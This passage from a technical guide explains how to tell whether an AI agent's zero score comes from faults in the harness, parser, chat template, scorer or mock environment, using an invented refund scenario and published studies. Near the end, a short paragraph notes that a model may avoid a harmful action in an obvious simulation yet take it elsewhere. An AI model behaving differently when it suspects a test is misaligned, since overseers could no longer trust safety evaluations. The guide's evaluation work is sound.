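The do-nothing agent is an even shorter script that sends the customer a closing message, makes no tool calls and ends the run normally. All six scenarios in the invented example require a change to the shop's records, so the agent should fail all six. Those failures alone prove little, because a scorer that rejects everything would produce them too. Together with the successful replays, they show that the scorer can distinguish a finished task from an untouched one.

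An unexpected pass by the do-nothing agent can help explain a zero-success result. If it passes a scenario that the real agent failed, either the real agent changed something it should have left alone, or the scorer never assessed the real agent's run.

A scorer can reject an untouched shop and still accept a wrong refund. The team should therefore also script near misses, such as refunding the right amount on the wrong order or paying the same refund twice. A scorer that accepts failures can't cause a zero, but it would inflate the scores once the team had repaired everything else. This error is large in benchmarks of security repairs. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that 83.1% of agents' patches stopped the original crash, but agents solved only 45.3% of the tasks under fuller tests. Le and colleagues describe a function in the programming language PHP that crashed on some combinations of input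 types. One plausible repair made the function reject those combinations, which stopped the crash but also broke valid calls. The repair passed the existing tests and failed only the test that PHP's developers had added with their own fix.

### Running a stronger model

A replay bypasses the model, so it can't show whether the prompt and tool descriptions are clear enough to work from. Running a stronger model on the same scenarios can test this. If it completes the refund, the team knows that an agent can get from the customer's request to the correct final record within 12 turns. If it fails every scenario, the prompt, the tools or the turn limit may be at fault, although the scenarios may also be too hard.

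A stronger model may work around a problem that stops a weaker one. In *Harness-Bench*, the open-source harness Goose gave agents a shell (a program for running typed commands) but no tool for reading text files. Other models read the files through the shell. Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, made 69 calls to tools that Goose didn't offer, all but one of them trying to read a file. These calls occurred in 33 of the 261 runs that Yao and colleagues inspected. A success by one of the other models would not have revealed this problem.

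A commercial model that sends its tool calls through its provider's interface bypasses the parser that the small model depends on, so the team should require both models to write their calls in the same text format.

The small model may not be running properly, especially if an outside company hosts it. Epoch AI tested several open-weight models through different hosts and found that some returned empty or incomplete replies. A chart in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* shows GLM-4.6 scoring around 80% on a science test with some hosts and below 40% with others. Evaluators therefore often try to reproduce a known score before they trust a new host. The team could do the same with a public test for which the small model's developer has published a score.

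### Checking credentials and actions from inside a run

A tool can appear connected and still fail on every request. In one of the configurations that Alier Forment and colleagues tested, the agent reached the repository through a server that needed a credential, a secret string that authorizes access to an account. The configuration file gave the name of the variable that held the credential, but without brackets, and the harness replaced variable names with their values only when they were in brackets. The server therefore started with the variable's name instead of the credential, and the repository service rejected every call.

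The result looked like an ordinary partial failure. The server was running, the harness had sent the model the full catalogue of tools, and the agent had called them and reported what it had managed to do. The record contained no error, and only the agent's closing message mentioned the variable name. The team fixed the credential and repeated the run three times, and it succeeded each time. The faulty run had also been the most expensive with this kind of tool access, so the correction reduced the share of that arm's spending that went to failed runs from over 40% to 12.9%.

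The check has to use the same connection as the agent, during a run, because checking beforehand that the server had started would not have revealed the fault. In the invented example, a script could look up an order whose contents the team knows, compare the result, change a record and then confirm the change in the shop's database. Testing all 14 tools this way would find rejected credentials, missing permissions and tools that never connected, but would miss a credential that expires halfway through a longer run or a limit that applies only when several runs share a server.

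Sometimes a harness executes an action without an error but does the wrong thing. *cua-speedrun* built a desktop application that records every key press and mouse action it receives, and first sent it predefined actions without a model. Of 94 kinds of input the system was supposed to support, 11 failed. For example, a request to type "<" produced ">", and accented letters disappeared. After corrections, all 94 passed in five repetitions each.

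The developers then gave models short instructions, such as clicking a coloured square, and compared the model's request with what the harness executed and what the application received. They counted a wrong request as a model error, and a correct request that the harness carried out wrongly as a harness error. The harness for Google's Gemini models reversed the direction of scrolling. Given a request to scroll down by five clicks of the mouse wheel, it scrolled up by 600. All six repetitions of the scrolling test failed before the correction, and all six passed after it. In an ordinary task log, this fault could look like the model's failure to find the lower part of a page.

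Cheng and colleagues apply the same standard to the 200 harness bugs in their collection. A test counts as reproducing a bug only if it fails on the faulty version in the way users reported and passes on the repaired one. If a test still fails after a repair, the team has not found the cause, or has found only one of several. Teams should keep these tests and rerun them whenever the harness changes.

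### Counting the runs that reached the scorer

If the scorer never assesses a run, the harness often stores a zero, which looks the same as a failed attempt. Liu found many such zeros on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking of AI agents. HAL had tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two harnesses, Tool-Calling, which was written for the benchmark, and the Generalist, which was written for general use. On the 41 tasks that involve looking up or changing records, the Generalist scored 13 points lower. A reader who took the zeros for failures might have concluded that a general-purpose agent is worse at customer service.

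τ-bench scores a run only when it formally ends. This happens when the agent calls a tool that closes the conversation, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop marker. The Generalist often sent one last message and shut down without waiting for a reply, so the scorer never ran. The scorer had assessed 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of the Generalist's, and HAL had stored the rest as failures.

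Liu graded the missing runs by replaying their recorded actions and applying the benchmark's own rule, without rerunning any agent. The Generalist's average rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the 13-point gap, although the Generalist still trailed slightly with most individual models. Much of the gain came from look-up tasks, which a run can pass by leaving the database unchanged, as it can with τ-bench's impossible tasks. Tool-Calling had already benefited from the same leniency, so the comparison is still fair. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist rose from 28% to 33%, and all 23 newly passed runs contained the required change. HAL's maintainers reproduced the finding and now describe the Generalist's published scores as a lower bound.

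Liu also found the reference solution mixed into HAL's records. τ-bench replays the reference solution in the agent's environment to work out the correct final state, and 68% of the 2,334 airline records listed the replayed actions as the agent's own. 58 of the records showed a complete solution even though the agent had made no tool calls. A team that runs positive controls should run them in a separate copy of the environment and label every logged action with its source.

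Connection errors and time limits can also produce false zeros. When Epoch AI compared hosting companies, it deliberately counted requests that still failed after several retries as wrong answers, and companies that limited the number of requests lost many points. Le and colleagues traced some timeouts to undocumented behaviour in the coding harness Claude Code, and they warn that such failures look exactly like a model's own.

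For each run in the invented example, the log should record whether the run ended normally and whether it was scored. If only two of the six runs had been scored, the result would be 0 in 2, and the upper bound on the success rate would be 78% instead of 39%. That bound assumes that the unscored runs resemble the scored ones, which is doubtful when the way a run ends determines whether it gets scored. If the team saves the final records of every run, it can score the missing ones later. Scoring every run doesn't prove that the scoring rule is correct. Alier Forment and colleagues' scoring program checked every run, but no run could meet one of the conditions it checked.

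### How much a working harness affects the score

Even a harness without faults can change the score a great deal, because harnesses differ in their prompts, their tools and how much of the earlier record they keep. Yao and colleagues tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general tasks, running each combination once. For nine of the models, average scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. For Qwen3.8-27B, they differed by 39.2 points, from 25.9 with Goose to 65.1 with OpenCode. Weaker models' scores tended to vary more. The share of tasks completed in full can also vary more than the average score. With GLM-5.3, that share ranged from 22% to 36%.

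The same study included 26 tasks with images or other non-text material. The reference solutions had passed all 26, so the scorer was able to record a success on each. Kimi-K3 completed none in full with OpenAI's Codex harness, but between six and eight with each of the other six harnesses. Anyone who had tested it only with Codex could have badly underestimated the model. Gemma-4-31B completed none in full with any of the seven harnesses, a total of 182 runs. That result is much stronger evidence of a limitation in the model than Kimi-K3's zero with Codex.

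Comparisons of harnesses on coding tasks mostly show moderate differences in score. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports differences of 0 to 8 points, most of them too uncertain to distinguish from zero. METR (2026) found that neither Claude Code nor Codex did better than METR's default harnesses with the two strong models it compared.

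The team in the invented example built its own harness and is testing a small model, so it shouldn't assume that the harness changes the score by only a few points. It could connect the simulated shop to an established harness and run the six scenarios there as well. One genuine success would refute the claim that the model can't do the tasks. Six more failures would make the team's own harness a less likely cause, but the mock environment or the scorer could still be at fault, because both set-ups would share them.

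## Finding errors in parsing and message format

Replaying a known solution can miss parsing errors because its author wrote it in a format the parser accepts. A real model writes its calls in the format it learned in training, and the parser may reject most of them even if every replay passes. The harness may also return tool results in a format unfamiliar to the model. To find these errors, the team has to compare the model's raw text with the action the harness executed, and the intended prompt with the tokens the model received.

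### One tool call from start to finish

In the refund scenario of the invented example, the agent might begin by looking up the order. That call passes through five steps:

1. The harness stores the conversation as a list of messages. Each message has a role: system for the general instructions, user for the customer, assistant for the model's own replies, and tool for the results of tool calls.
2. The chat template, a short program that comes with the model, joins the messages into one text and puts markers around each to show its role. The model server, the software that runs the model, converts this text into tokens.
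3. The model generates a reply until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.
4. The parser looks for a tool call in the reply. In many set-ups it belongs to the model server, which returns the call in a separate field from the ordinary text.
5. The harness executes the call in the mock environment and adds the result to the list as a new message, and the chat template renders the whole list again for the next turn.

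The call or its result can go missing at several of these steps, often without an error message.

| Fault | What happens | What a simple log shows |
|---|---|---|
| The model puts the call in a code block or after a sentence | A strict parser finds no call | A text reply |
| The model begins its reply with a speaker label | A strict parser finds no call | A text reply |
| The model writes several calls in one reply | The parser keeps the first and drops the rest | One successful call |
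| The reply reaches the length limit | The call has no closing bracket | A malformed call |
| The model misnames an argument | The tool ignores the argument | A successful call with a plausible result |
| The harness gives the result the wrong role | The template renders it in an unfamiliar form | A normal turn |

Real systems can also accept misnamed arguments without reporting an error. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent plausible but wrong filter names to 15 public research databases. Ten ignored at least one wrong name and reported success with the unfiltered count, which was up to 691 times too large. A harness can catch this by rejecting any argument not on the tool's published list. When Dip and colleagues tested agents on nine real databases with documentation that misnamed one filter, this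 check alone cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.0%.

### Calls that the parser rejects or drops

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, compared six harnesses that handled failed calls differently (the later section on turn thresholds covers the main result). An early version of the prompt demonstrated the reply format with a short dialogue that had speaker labels. Models copied the label "you:" into their replies, and the parser rejected those replies. This happened more often in some harnesses than in others, so a difference in task success could have come from the label instead of from how the harnesses handled failures. Gumaan removed the labels from the demonstration, made the parser strip any leading label, and repeated the whole experiment.

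The same fault could distort a test of the three proposed fixes. Suppose two arms of the invented evaluation would each complete 40% of refunds if no calls were rejected, a refund takes five calls, and one rejected call makes the run fail. If the model adds a label that causes rejection to 5% of its replies in one arm and 20% in the other, the arms will succeed 31% and 13% of the time. Someone comparing only the success rates would attribute the difference to the fix.

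Some format errors remained after the correction. In 18% of its actions, the model wrote prose instead of the function call the harness required, for example saying it had cancelled a meeting without calling the function to do so. Gumaan attributes these errors to the limits of a model with half a billion parameters. In another 5%, the harness caused the error by cutting calls short at the experiment's limit of 32 tokens per reply.

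Dropped calls are harder to notice than rejected ones, because part of the reply still works. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) uses a parser that removes any code-block marks, tries to read the whole reply as JSON, and otherwise takes the first complete JSON object it finds. That works well in a test that asks for one action per reply. In the invented shop, an agent might request the customer record and the order record in the same reply, and a harness with this parser could execute only the first request. The next prompt would contain two calls and one result, and the agent might invent the missing order details. The harness should either execute every call in order or return an error that lists the ones it dropped.

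A parser fault can also make a model look as though it never uses tools. *ToolFailBench* (2026) tested 22 models, and two, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, had no properly executed calls on tasks that required tools. Some of their answers still cited a tool and gave plausible values. Logs for glm-4-9b showed directly that it had made no calls, but the parser may have contributed to mistral-7b's zero. *ToolFailBench* left both models out of its main ranking, a sensible way to treat a zero with an unresolved parser problem.

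Models can score zero on the same task for different reasons. *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested 16 open-weight models and GPT-5 on 30 tool-use tasks of increasing difficulty. On one planning task, ministral-3:8b made the right sequence of calls but then wrote its answer as text instead of calling the function that submits it. It failed all five runs, but passed all five when the prompt said it must call that function. Four other models still failed all five runs with the same instruction because they went wrong before they had anything to submit.

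### Tool results with the wrong role

Errors in messages sent back to the model are especially easy to miss, because the run continues and receives a score. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* describes one in a local copy of a competition's coding evaluation. The agent framework, google-adk, chose the role for tool results based on the model's name. Because the served model's name contained "gemma4", the framework used the role "tool_responses" instead of "tool". The model solved 3 and 5 tasks in two rounds of 24, compared with 4 and 4 on the hosted system, so the success rates didn't look unusual.

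The team found the error by rebuilding 114 prompts from its logs and comparing their token counts with those the model server had reported. With the role "tool_responses", 106 prompts matched, and with "tool", none did. In the source code of the framework's releases 1.34.0 to 1.39.1, the role changes to "tool_responses" if the model's name contains "gemma4". In releases 2.5 to 2.11, "gemma-4" also triggers the change. Updating the framework or renaming the model could therefore change how every tool result appears in the model's prompt.

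A mismatch between field names can remove text from the prompt. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a harness can include that reasoning in later prompts. The model server in this study read earlier reasoning from a field called "reasoning" and silently ignored "reasoning_content", where google-adk put it. The competition's harness avoided the loss by filling in both fields. When the team removed the "reasoning" field as a test, all 55 pieces of earlier reasoning disappeared from the prompts.

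The same project tested four such errors, including the wrong role and the missing reasoning, and detected no effect on the solve rate. It ran 231 tasks four times in each configuration, and all five configurations, including the correct one, solved between 21.8% and 24.6% of their runs. The largest estimated loss was 2.1 points, for the missing reasoning, though the data are consistent with a loss of up to 5.1 points. Runs without the earlier reasoning took longer, averaging 137 seconds instead of 78, and 11.5% of them reached the time limit unsolved, compared with 1.8%. A shorter limit might have caused more of them to fail. The experiment covered only one small model and one agent design, and AI agents rather than human reviewers checked the work. Even so, the result is a reason to seek further evidence before blaming a zero on a wrong message role.

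Karmakar and Chatterjee suspect a more damaging template error in one of their own results. Mistral-small3.2, which has 24 billion parameters, passed 93% of runs on tasks that needed a single tool call. It passed only 16% on tasks where the result of one call feeds a second call, while a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters passed 80%. They suggest that the larger model's template may have been incompatible with the way the server handles tool calls, but they did not test this. Their explanation fits the results, because chained tasks are the first in the benchmark that require a new call based on an earlier result, but a model that is bad at chaining calls would produce the same results. A good first test would be to render the prompt for a second turn and compare it with the format that the model's developer documents.

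### Auditing the logs

An audit is possible only if the harness saved enough detail about each turn. The log should contain the rendered prompt or its tokens, the model's complete raw text, the reason generation stopped, every call the parser extracted, and the action the harness executed. If the log contains only parsed actions, a call the parser rejected looks the same as a call the model never made.

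Sorting the raw text automatically can narrow the search. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) classifies failed predictions by inspecting the raw output before parsing. It separates empty replies, replies in which none of its parser variants finds a call, and readable calls with a wrong name or argument. The second group can include both replies with no call and replies with a valid call in a format that none of the parser variants recognises, so someone has to read them to tell which is which.

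Six runs of at most 12 turns produce at most 72 replies, so the team in the invented example can read all of them. Whoever reads them should decide whether each reply contains a call that follows the prompt's instructions, and which call it is, before looking at what the parser did. The most important figure is the share of the model's valid calls that the parser rejected. The team should also count how often the parser extracted a call that the model had not made.

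Larger evaluations have to check a sample of replies. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) checked 500 by hand, spread over tasks and model families. The parser extracted an answer from 98.7% of them, with a false positive rate of 0.9%. A parser for tool calls may do worse, since it has to read a function's name and every argument correctly instead of one final answer.

The sample should cover every model and every arm separately, because parser errors can be concentrated in a single model or arm. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on one multiple-choice science test, a pattern-matching parser failed on 97.6% of the replies from the smallest EuroLLM model (1.7 billion parameters), but on almost none from the two larger EuroLLM models. Testing the parser only on the larger models would have missed this problem.

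To check the prompts, the team can take a conversation that already contains a tool result, render it with the template that the model's developer publishes, and compare the tokens with those the server received. The comparison should include the descriptions of all 14 tools, since the model can't use a tool that the template left out. If the server doesn't reveal its tokens, the team can compare token counts, but this will miss any change that leaves the length the same. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* reports a test with deliberately introduced template errors, in which comparing token counts caught 13 of 21 and comparing the tokens themselves caught all 24.

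The audit should also trace each malformed call to the end of its run. In an early two-agent design from the same project, one agent passed the task to a second agent, which wrote the code. When the second agent ended with a malformed tool call, the first submitted an empty patch, so the result looked as if the agents had found nothing to change.

### Why a repaired parser needs new runs

Suppose the audit shows that the parser rejected a valid order look-up in the third turn of the refund run. The team can run a repaired parser over the old log to confirm that the call was valid, but it can't tell from the log whether the refund would have succeeded, because the agent received an error message or nothing at all instead of the order record, and everything it wrote afterwards depended on that.

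A single rejected call can affect the rest of a run. In one of the runs that Gumaan published, the agent had converted 88 kilometres to miles and had to save the answer in a file. It gave the file's content as str(54.6806), a valid Python expression, but the harness rejected the call. The agent then repeated the same call in each of its four remaining steps. The run would have continued differently if the harness had accepted the expression, but the log doesn't show how.

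The problem is even clearer when the environment reacts to the agent. In *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026), language models played repeated hide-and-seek against programs that adapt to their opponent. Each move changes what both players know in the next round, so correcting one move in an old log would make the later rounds meaningless. In one condition, the harness substituted a random move in 30 of 1,000 decisions because the model's reply had been cut short. The paper kept those rounds in its results, so the score measures the model together with the fallback rule.

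Liu could score the unscored τ-bench runs from their logs because the harness had already executed the agents' actions. Re-parsing is also enough for a test with one reply per question, where no later turn depends on the parser. For runs with several turns, the team can use old logs to show that the parser was faulty and to test the repair, but it needs new runs to measure the success rate. The team should keep the old logs and repeat every scenario in every arm, because repeating only the failures could raise the success rate but not lower it.

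### Strict and lenient parsing

To repair the parser, the team has to decide which formats it will accept. Karmakar and Chatterjee counted only calls in the server's separate field, treated JSON in ordinary text as no call, and excluded models that failed a preliminary test of this format. This strict rule makes sense for their purpose, which was to measure how well models use the built-in tool-calling format. Gumaan argues that a harness should not score a formatting habit, such as a leading label, as a failure to use tools, which is reasonable in a study of how agents respond to failed calls.

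Studies also differ in how they count replies that remain unreadable. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* counts them as incorrect and allows no retries or manual corrections. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* excludes them from its accuracy figures, even though it attributes them to the models and not to the parser. Excluding them could make a model that often writes unreadable replies look better than it is. After a zero-success result, it would also raise the upper bound on the success rate, because the sample is smaller.

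How to score format errors depends on whether the team wants to claim that the model does not do the task or that it cannot. If the claim is "does not", a format error is a model failure when the deployed system would reject it too, so the team should test with the parser the shop will use. Lenient parsing is fairer if the claim is "cannot".

With lenient parsing, the harness may act on text the model didn't mean as a call. For example, an agent might write out a refund call as one option and then say it should check the order first. A parser that takes the first complete JSON object would issue the refund. The team can reduce this risk by accepting only harmless variations, such as a code block around the whole reply, a leading label or a stray comma. The parser should never guess a missing argument or replace an unknown function name with a similar one. The team should settle these rules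 before the new runs, use them in every arm, and count the repaired replies in each.

Constrained decoding, tested in a later section, is meant to prevent malformed calls during generation. Before trying it, the team could run the six scenarios once with the strict parser and once with the lenient one. If both sets of runs had no successes and the audit found no valid calls among the rejected replies, the parser would be an unlikely cause.

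## Testing whether the mock environment accepts valid actions

Even a correctly parsed tool call fails if the mock environment has no reply for it. People who write mock environments usually have one solution in mind and support only the calls it needs. Replaying the reference solution then succeeds, but an agent that takes another reasonable approach gets an error. In the invented example, the team wrote the simulated shop and the reference refund together, so a successful replay is weak evidence that other approaches work.

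### Where tool replies come from

How many valid actions an environment rejects depends largely on how it produces its replies.

| Source of replies | Repeatability | Valid actions it may reject |
|---|---|---|
| Canned replies written in advance | The same call always gets the same reply | Any call the author did not expect |
| Rule-based simulator that keeps records | Complete, if every run starts from the same records and date | Operations and search options that nobody programmed |
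| Language model that makes up replies | Low, because replies vary and records can change by mistake | Few, unless the model invents a rule or forgets an earlier change |
| Real software in an isolated copy | Lower than a simulator's, because IDs, dates and versions change | Only those that the real system rejects, if the copy has the same settings |

*Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) uses a language model to generate canned replies. The model reads the descriptions of a set of tools and writes a user request, an ordered list of the calls it expects, and a made-up output for each call. A harness can then feed these outputs to an agent and compare the agent's calls with the list. A team can use this to test an agent on new tools without access to a live system, but there is no output for a call that isn't on the list.

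In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a rule-based simulator to train and test small open models. It includes an office with 18 tools and an online shop with 17. Each call reads or changes stored records, so an agent can combine the supported calls in any sensible order.

*Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) uses a language model to write the replies of 281 tools. The paper rejects canned replies because they can't reflect a customer's current state or what happened earlier in the conversation, and live systems because they limit the number of requests, often have no separate test copy, and could change real customers' data. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) uses stored replies where they exist and a language model for the rest.

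A language model simulating an environment can reply to almost any call, but it is bad at keeping the environment's records correct. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the current records, a tool call and the tool's source code, and asked for the reply and the changes to the records. It then compared their answers with what the code did. When a call changed nothing, the models kept the records correct at least 97% of the time. When a call changed one or two values, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the right reply 80% of the time but the right records only 22% of the time. With seven or more changes, its records were right 4% of the time. The models answered without extended reasoning, and an exact comparison may count an unpredictable timestamp as an error, so a simulator with more help might do better. Still, an agent in such an environment could read that its refund had succeeded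 and then fail because the records were wrong.

### How valid actions fail

An unsupported call is especially damaging when the error message doesn't explain the problem. Suppose the agent in the invented example searches for an order by the customer's email address, but the mock environment supports only order numbers. The message "request failed" could mean that the customer has no orders, that the tool is down, or that the agent should search another way. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared two ways of simulating personal applications and found that the baseline produced generic errors where the real server returned specific codes.

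Mock environments also differ from real systems in less obvious ways. *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark of simulated office services, compared its services with replies captured from real accounts and found 11 recurring kinds of bug. Some mock services lacked items that every real account contains, and others changed the wrong records after a write. An agent that relied on one of the missing items would fail even though its call was correct.

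Canned replies can also contradict each other. Karumuri and colleagues acknowledge that they generate the outputs of successive calls independently, so an ID in one output may not match the ID in the next. In the invented shop, a customer look-up might return order 1047, while the order look-up returns order 2210. An agent could reasonably stop and ask about the mismatch, or it might miss it and refund the wrong order. Karumuri and colleagues suggest keeping a shared record of values for the whole scenario.

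A write may also fail to appear in later reads. AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent security, has a tool for cancelling calendar events. According to the tool's description, a cancelled event will no longer appear in the calendar. The tool marks the event as cancelled, but both tools for finding events still return it. An agent that checks its work might keep cancelling the event until it runs out of turns.

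### An audit of tools against their descriptions

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) found the calendar fault while checking whether simulated tools behave as described. Their main audit covered 34 tools in four benchmarks. For most of these tools, they turned the description into a contract that software can check. Each contract lists the conditions that must hold before a call, the changes the call should make, and the arguments that should affect the result. Each clause cites the text it comes from.

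A program then starts a fresh environment, saves its records, calls the tool and compares the new records with the contract. It also tries calls that break the stated conditions. One benchmark, MedAgentBench, was not connected to this program, so the team read its code by hand. They confirmed every finding in the source code, and they first found most of the faults by reading rather than by running the program.

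The main audit confirmed seven tool defects, with at least one in each benchmark. The table shows four of them, plus the calendar fault, which a follow-up audit found.

| Benchmark | What the agent reads | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, telecom | A phone line must be active before anyone adds data to it | Adds data to a suspended line and bills for it |
| MedAgentBench, medical records | The write request "executed successfully" | Writes nothing |
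| AgentDojo, travel | A car rental has an end time | Leaves the end time out of the stored reservation but repeats it in the confirmation |
| AgentDojo, calendar | A cancelled event disappears from the calendar | Keeps returning the event |
| MM-ToolSandbox, payments | The agent can choose how to sort the results | Ignores the choice |

The main audit and its follow-ups together covered all 25 AgentDojo tools that change records, and at least 5 of them differed from their descriptions.

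The team wrote small patches for two τ²-bench defects to see whether the scores would change. They replayed ten reference solutions, and all the verdicts stayed the same because none of those solutions triggered either defect. They then altered the reference solutions of 1,120 telecom tasks so that each suspended the line, added data and reactivated the line. All 1,120 passed with the faulty tool and failed with the repaired one. These altered solutions were built to trigger the defect, so the result doesn't show how many published scores are wrong. The other patch fixed an airline tool that never released the seats of a cancelled reservation. It changed no verdict on six constructed paths, because the scorer compares the whole database with the reference and the extra booking in each path had already made the run fail.

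All five tools in the table accept too much, report too much or ignore something. Such faults are more likely to inflate a score than to cause a zero, although they can mislead an agent that checks its work. The method is also poorly suited to finding tools that refuse too much, because none of its six defect classes covers a tool that rejects a call its description allows, and the program checks a call's effects only if the call succeeds. A team investigating a zero should add a rule that reports a violation when all the stated conditions hold and the tool still returns an error.

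Passing such a check doesn't show that a tool is sound. When Bellibatlu and colleagues inserted defects into real benchmark tools, the program detected 11 and missed 33. The contract covered 29 of the 33 missed defects, but no test call made the tool behave differently.

### Simulated customers

A simulated customer can also block a valid way of completing the task. In Kovalenko and Redchych's study, a scripted user confirms proposals, supplies missing information once, and otherwise ends the conversation. Two models that ask the same question get the same answer, so comparisons are fair. However, Kovalenko and Redchych acknowledge that the user never changes its mind and confirms every proposal it recognises, even one to act on the wrong item.

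A scripted customer that agrees to everything can make an agent fail. If the agent in the invented example proposed refunding the wrong order, a real customer would probably object, and the agent could correct itself. The scripted customer would agree, so the mistake would remain when the run is scored. A script that answers only once could also end the run when the agent asks a second question, such as which item was damaged after already asking for the order number.

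Customers played by a language model are more flexible but make their own mistakes. Gholami and colleagues had a model check 1,272 messages from their simulated user, and it flagged 543 for problems such as ignoring the context, repeating an earlier message or not advancing the task. The same model rewrote 536 of the flagged messages, and the defects found by a separate set of fixed rules fell from 335 to 197. Human annotators preferred the rewritten version in 76 of 120 pairs. Gholami and colleagues warn that the measured difficulty of their benchmark still reflects both the agent and the simulated user. After a zero-success result, the team should therefore read the simulated customer's messages in every failed run and mark any that a real customer would be unlikely to send.

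### Finding and repairing unhandled calls

The team can look for missing replies in five steps:

1. Ask several people who haven't seen the reference solution, and several other models, to solve each scenario with the same tools. Ask the people to try more than one route, such as starting from the customer's email address instead of the order number.
2. Log every call that the mock environment has no rule for, with its arguments and the records at that moment. Log these separately from deliberate refusals, such as rejecting a refund larger than the order.
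3. Label each unhandled call valid or invalid, depending on whether the real shop would accept it in the same state. The person doing this shouldn't know which model or arm made the call.
4. Extend the mock environment so that valid calls work and invalid ones return the real shop's error message.
5. Replay the reference solutions, run the do-nothing agent again, and then repeat every scenario in every arm.

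The second step could follow *NovaFabric* (2026), a tool for recording and replaying agents' runs. By default, its replay stops at any call without a recorded response and records the mismatch. A more permissive setting records every mismatch but lets the replay continue. For the invented evaluation, continuing would find more gaps per run, but stopping is safer for runs that count towards the score, because an error the mock environment should not have returned may affect the agent's later behaviour.

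For the third step, the team can send the same call to the real shop's test system, if there is one. Both systems must start with the same records. *MCP-Persona* reconstructs the state before each real call and loads it into the simulator, so that a missing customer record isn't mistaken for a fault in the simulator's logic.

The team can stop searching when new people and models no longer find valid calls that fail. Even if sixty more valid calls all succeed, the failure rate could still be about 5% per call, by the earlier 3/n rule. At that rate, about a third of runs with eight valid calls would have at least one fail. The true rate could be higher because calls within a run are not independent.

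### An invented case: listing a directory

Suppose that one of the 14 tools in the invented example lists the files in the shop's policy folder and another reads them. The prompt mentions the folder but not the names of its files. Whoever wrote the reference solution knew that the refund rules were in "refunds.txt" and read that file directly, so the mock environment supports reading but not listing. The small model reasonably calls the listing tool first and gets the reply "invalid request". It then tells the customer that it can't access the refund policy and ends the run.

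Most of the earlier checks would miss this. The replay passes, the do-nothing agent fails as it should, and the parser reads the call correctly. A stronger model might succeed by guessing the file name. Testing all 14 tools from inside a run would reveal the fault, but it would miss one in which listing works for the main folder and fails for its subfolders.

The fault could easily produce zero successes. Suppose the agent would complete half of its refunds if listing the folder worked, but it tries to list it first in four out of five runs and always gives up after the error. Its success rate falls from 50% to 10%, and the chance that six refunds in a row fail rises from under 2% to 53%.

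The log of unhandled calls might look like this:

| Unhandled call | Label | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| List the files in the policy folder | Valid | Return the names of the stored files |
| Find an order by email address | Valid, because the real shop allows it | Search the stored orders |
| Read "refund-rules.pdf", which doesn't exist | Invalid | Return the real "file not found" message |
| Issue a refund without an order number | Invalid | Return the real message about the missing argument |

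The list of files should come from the same records that the read tool uses. If the team instead adds a canned list that includes "shipping.txt", an agent that opens that file may get another false error.

Rerunning every arm matters because the fault could make an unrelated fix look useful. For example, an arm with fewer tools might lack the listing tool, so the model would have to guess the file name and might succeed more often. The team could then wrongly conclude that the model had struggled to choose among 14 tools.

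### When strictness belongs to the task

One objection is that real systems also reject reasonable actions. A shop's software may search only by order number, and an agent that can't work within that limit isn't ready for customers. Extending the mock environment whenever an agent gets stuck could make the test easier than the job.

The objection holds for refusals that the real system would also make. In Kovalenko and Redchych's simulated shop, an agent can't cancel an order that has already shipped, and the correct result is to leave the order alone. An environment that is too lenient also distorts a test, as τ²-bench's missing check on suspended lines shows. But when the simulated shop refuses an action only because nobody programmed the reply, the refusal doesn't show how the agent would cope with the real shop.

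A strict but fair grading rule can produce a zero score even when the environment works. In two kinds of office task in Kovalenko and Redchych's study, the user gives a first name that two contacts share, and the agent has to ask which one is meant. Guessing counts as a failure, even if the guess is correct. The original 4-billion-parameter model and nine fine-tuned versions all scored 0% on both kinds. The rule is reasonable, since one fine-tuned version invited the wrong person in 22 of 45 meeting tasks. Every task also had a verified reference solution, which makes it less likely that a fault blocked valid actions.

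Bellibatlu and colleagues propose that a simplification is harmless if and only if the agent can read about it. By that standard, the invented shop may reject searches by email if the tool's description says that it accepts only order numbers. I think this is enough to support a claim that the model cannot do the task, because the agent has a fair chance to adapt. If the real shop would accept searches by email, though, it isn't enough to support a claim that the model does not do the task there.

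For every invalid action the environment is built to refuse, the team should also test that it accepts a similar valid one. *Doc2Harness* (2026), a benchmark in which models build harnesses for coding agents, checks that a file tool blocks links to files outside the agent's workspace. A tool that blocks every link would pass this check, even though it would also block legitimate links inside the workspace. In the invented shop, the team should test both that the refund tool rejects a refund above the item's price and that it accepts one for the exact price.

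### Settings that look artificial

Even a mock environment that accepts every valid action may affect whether a model attempts one. A shop with three orders and a customer called "Test User" may look like an exercise, and the model might describe a refund instead of issuing it. This is a particular problem for safety evaluations that claim a model does not take a harmful action, because a model that never attempts the action in an obvious simulation might still attempt it elsewhere. The log of unhandled calls won't show this, because the model never makes the call. The team could make the names, dates and surrounding records more realistic, keep the task and rules the same, and compare how often the model attempts the action in each version.

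## Sorting failed runs by cause and reporting them

Checking the harness, the parser and the mock environment can show which faults exist, but not which of the six failures in the invented example they caused. That requires reading each run's transcript, which records everything the model wrote, the harness executed and the tools returned.

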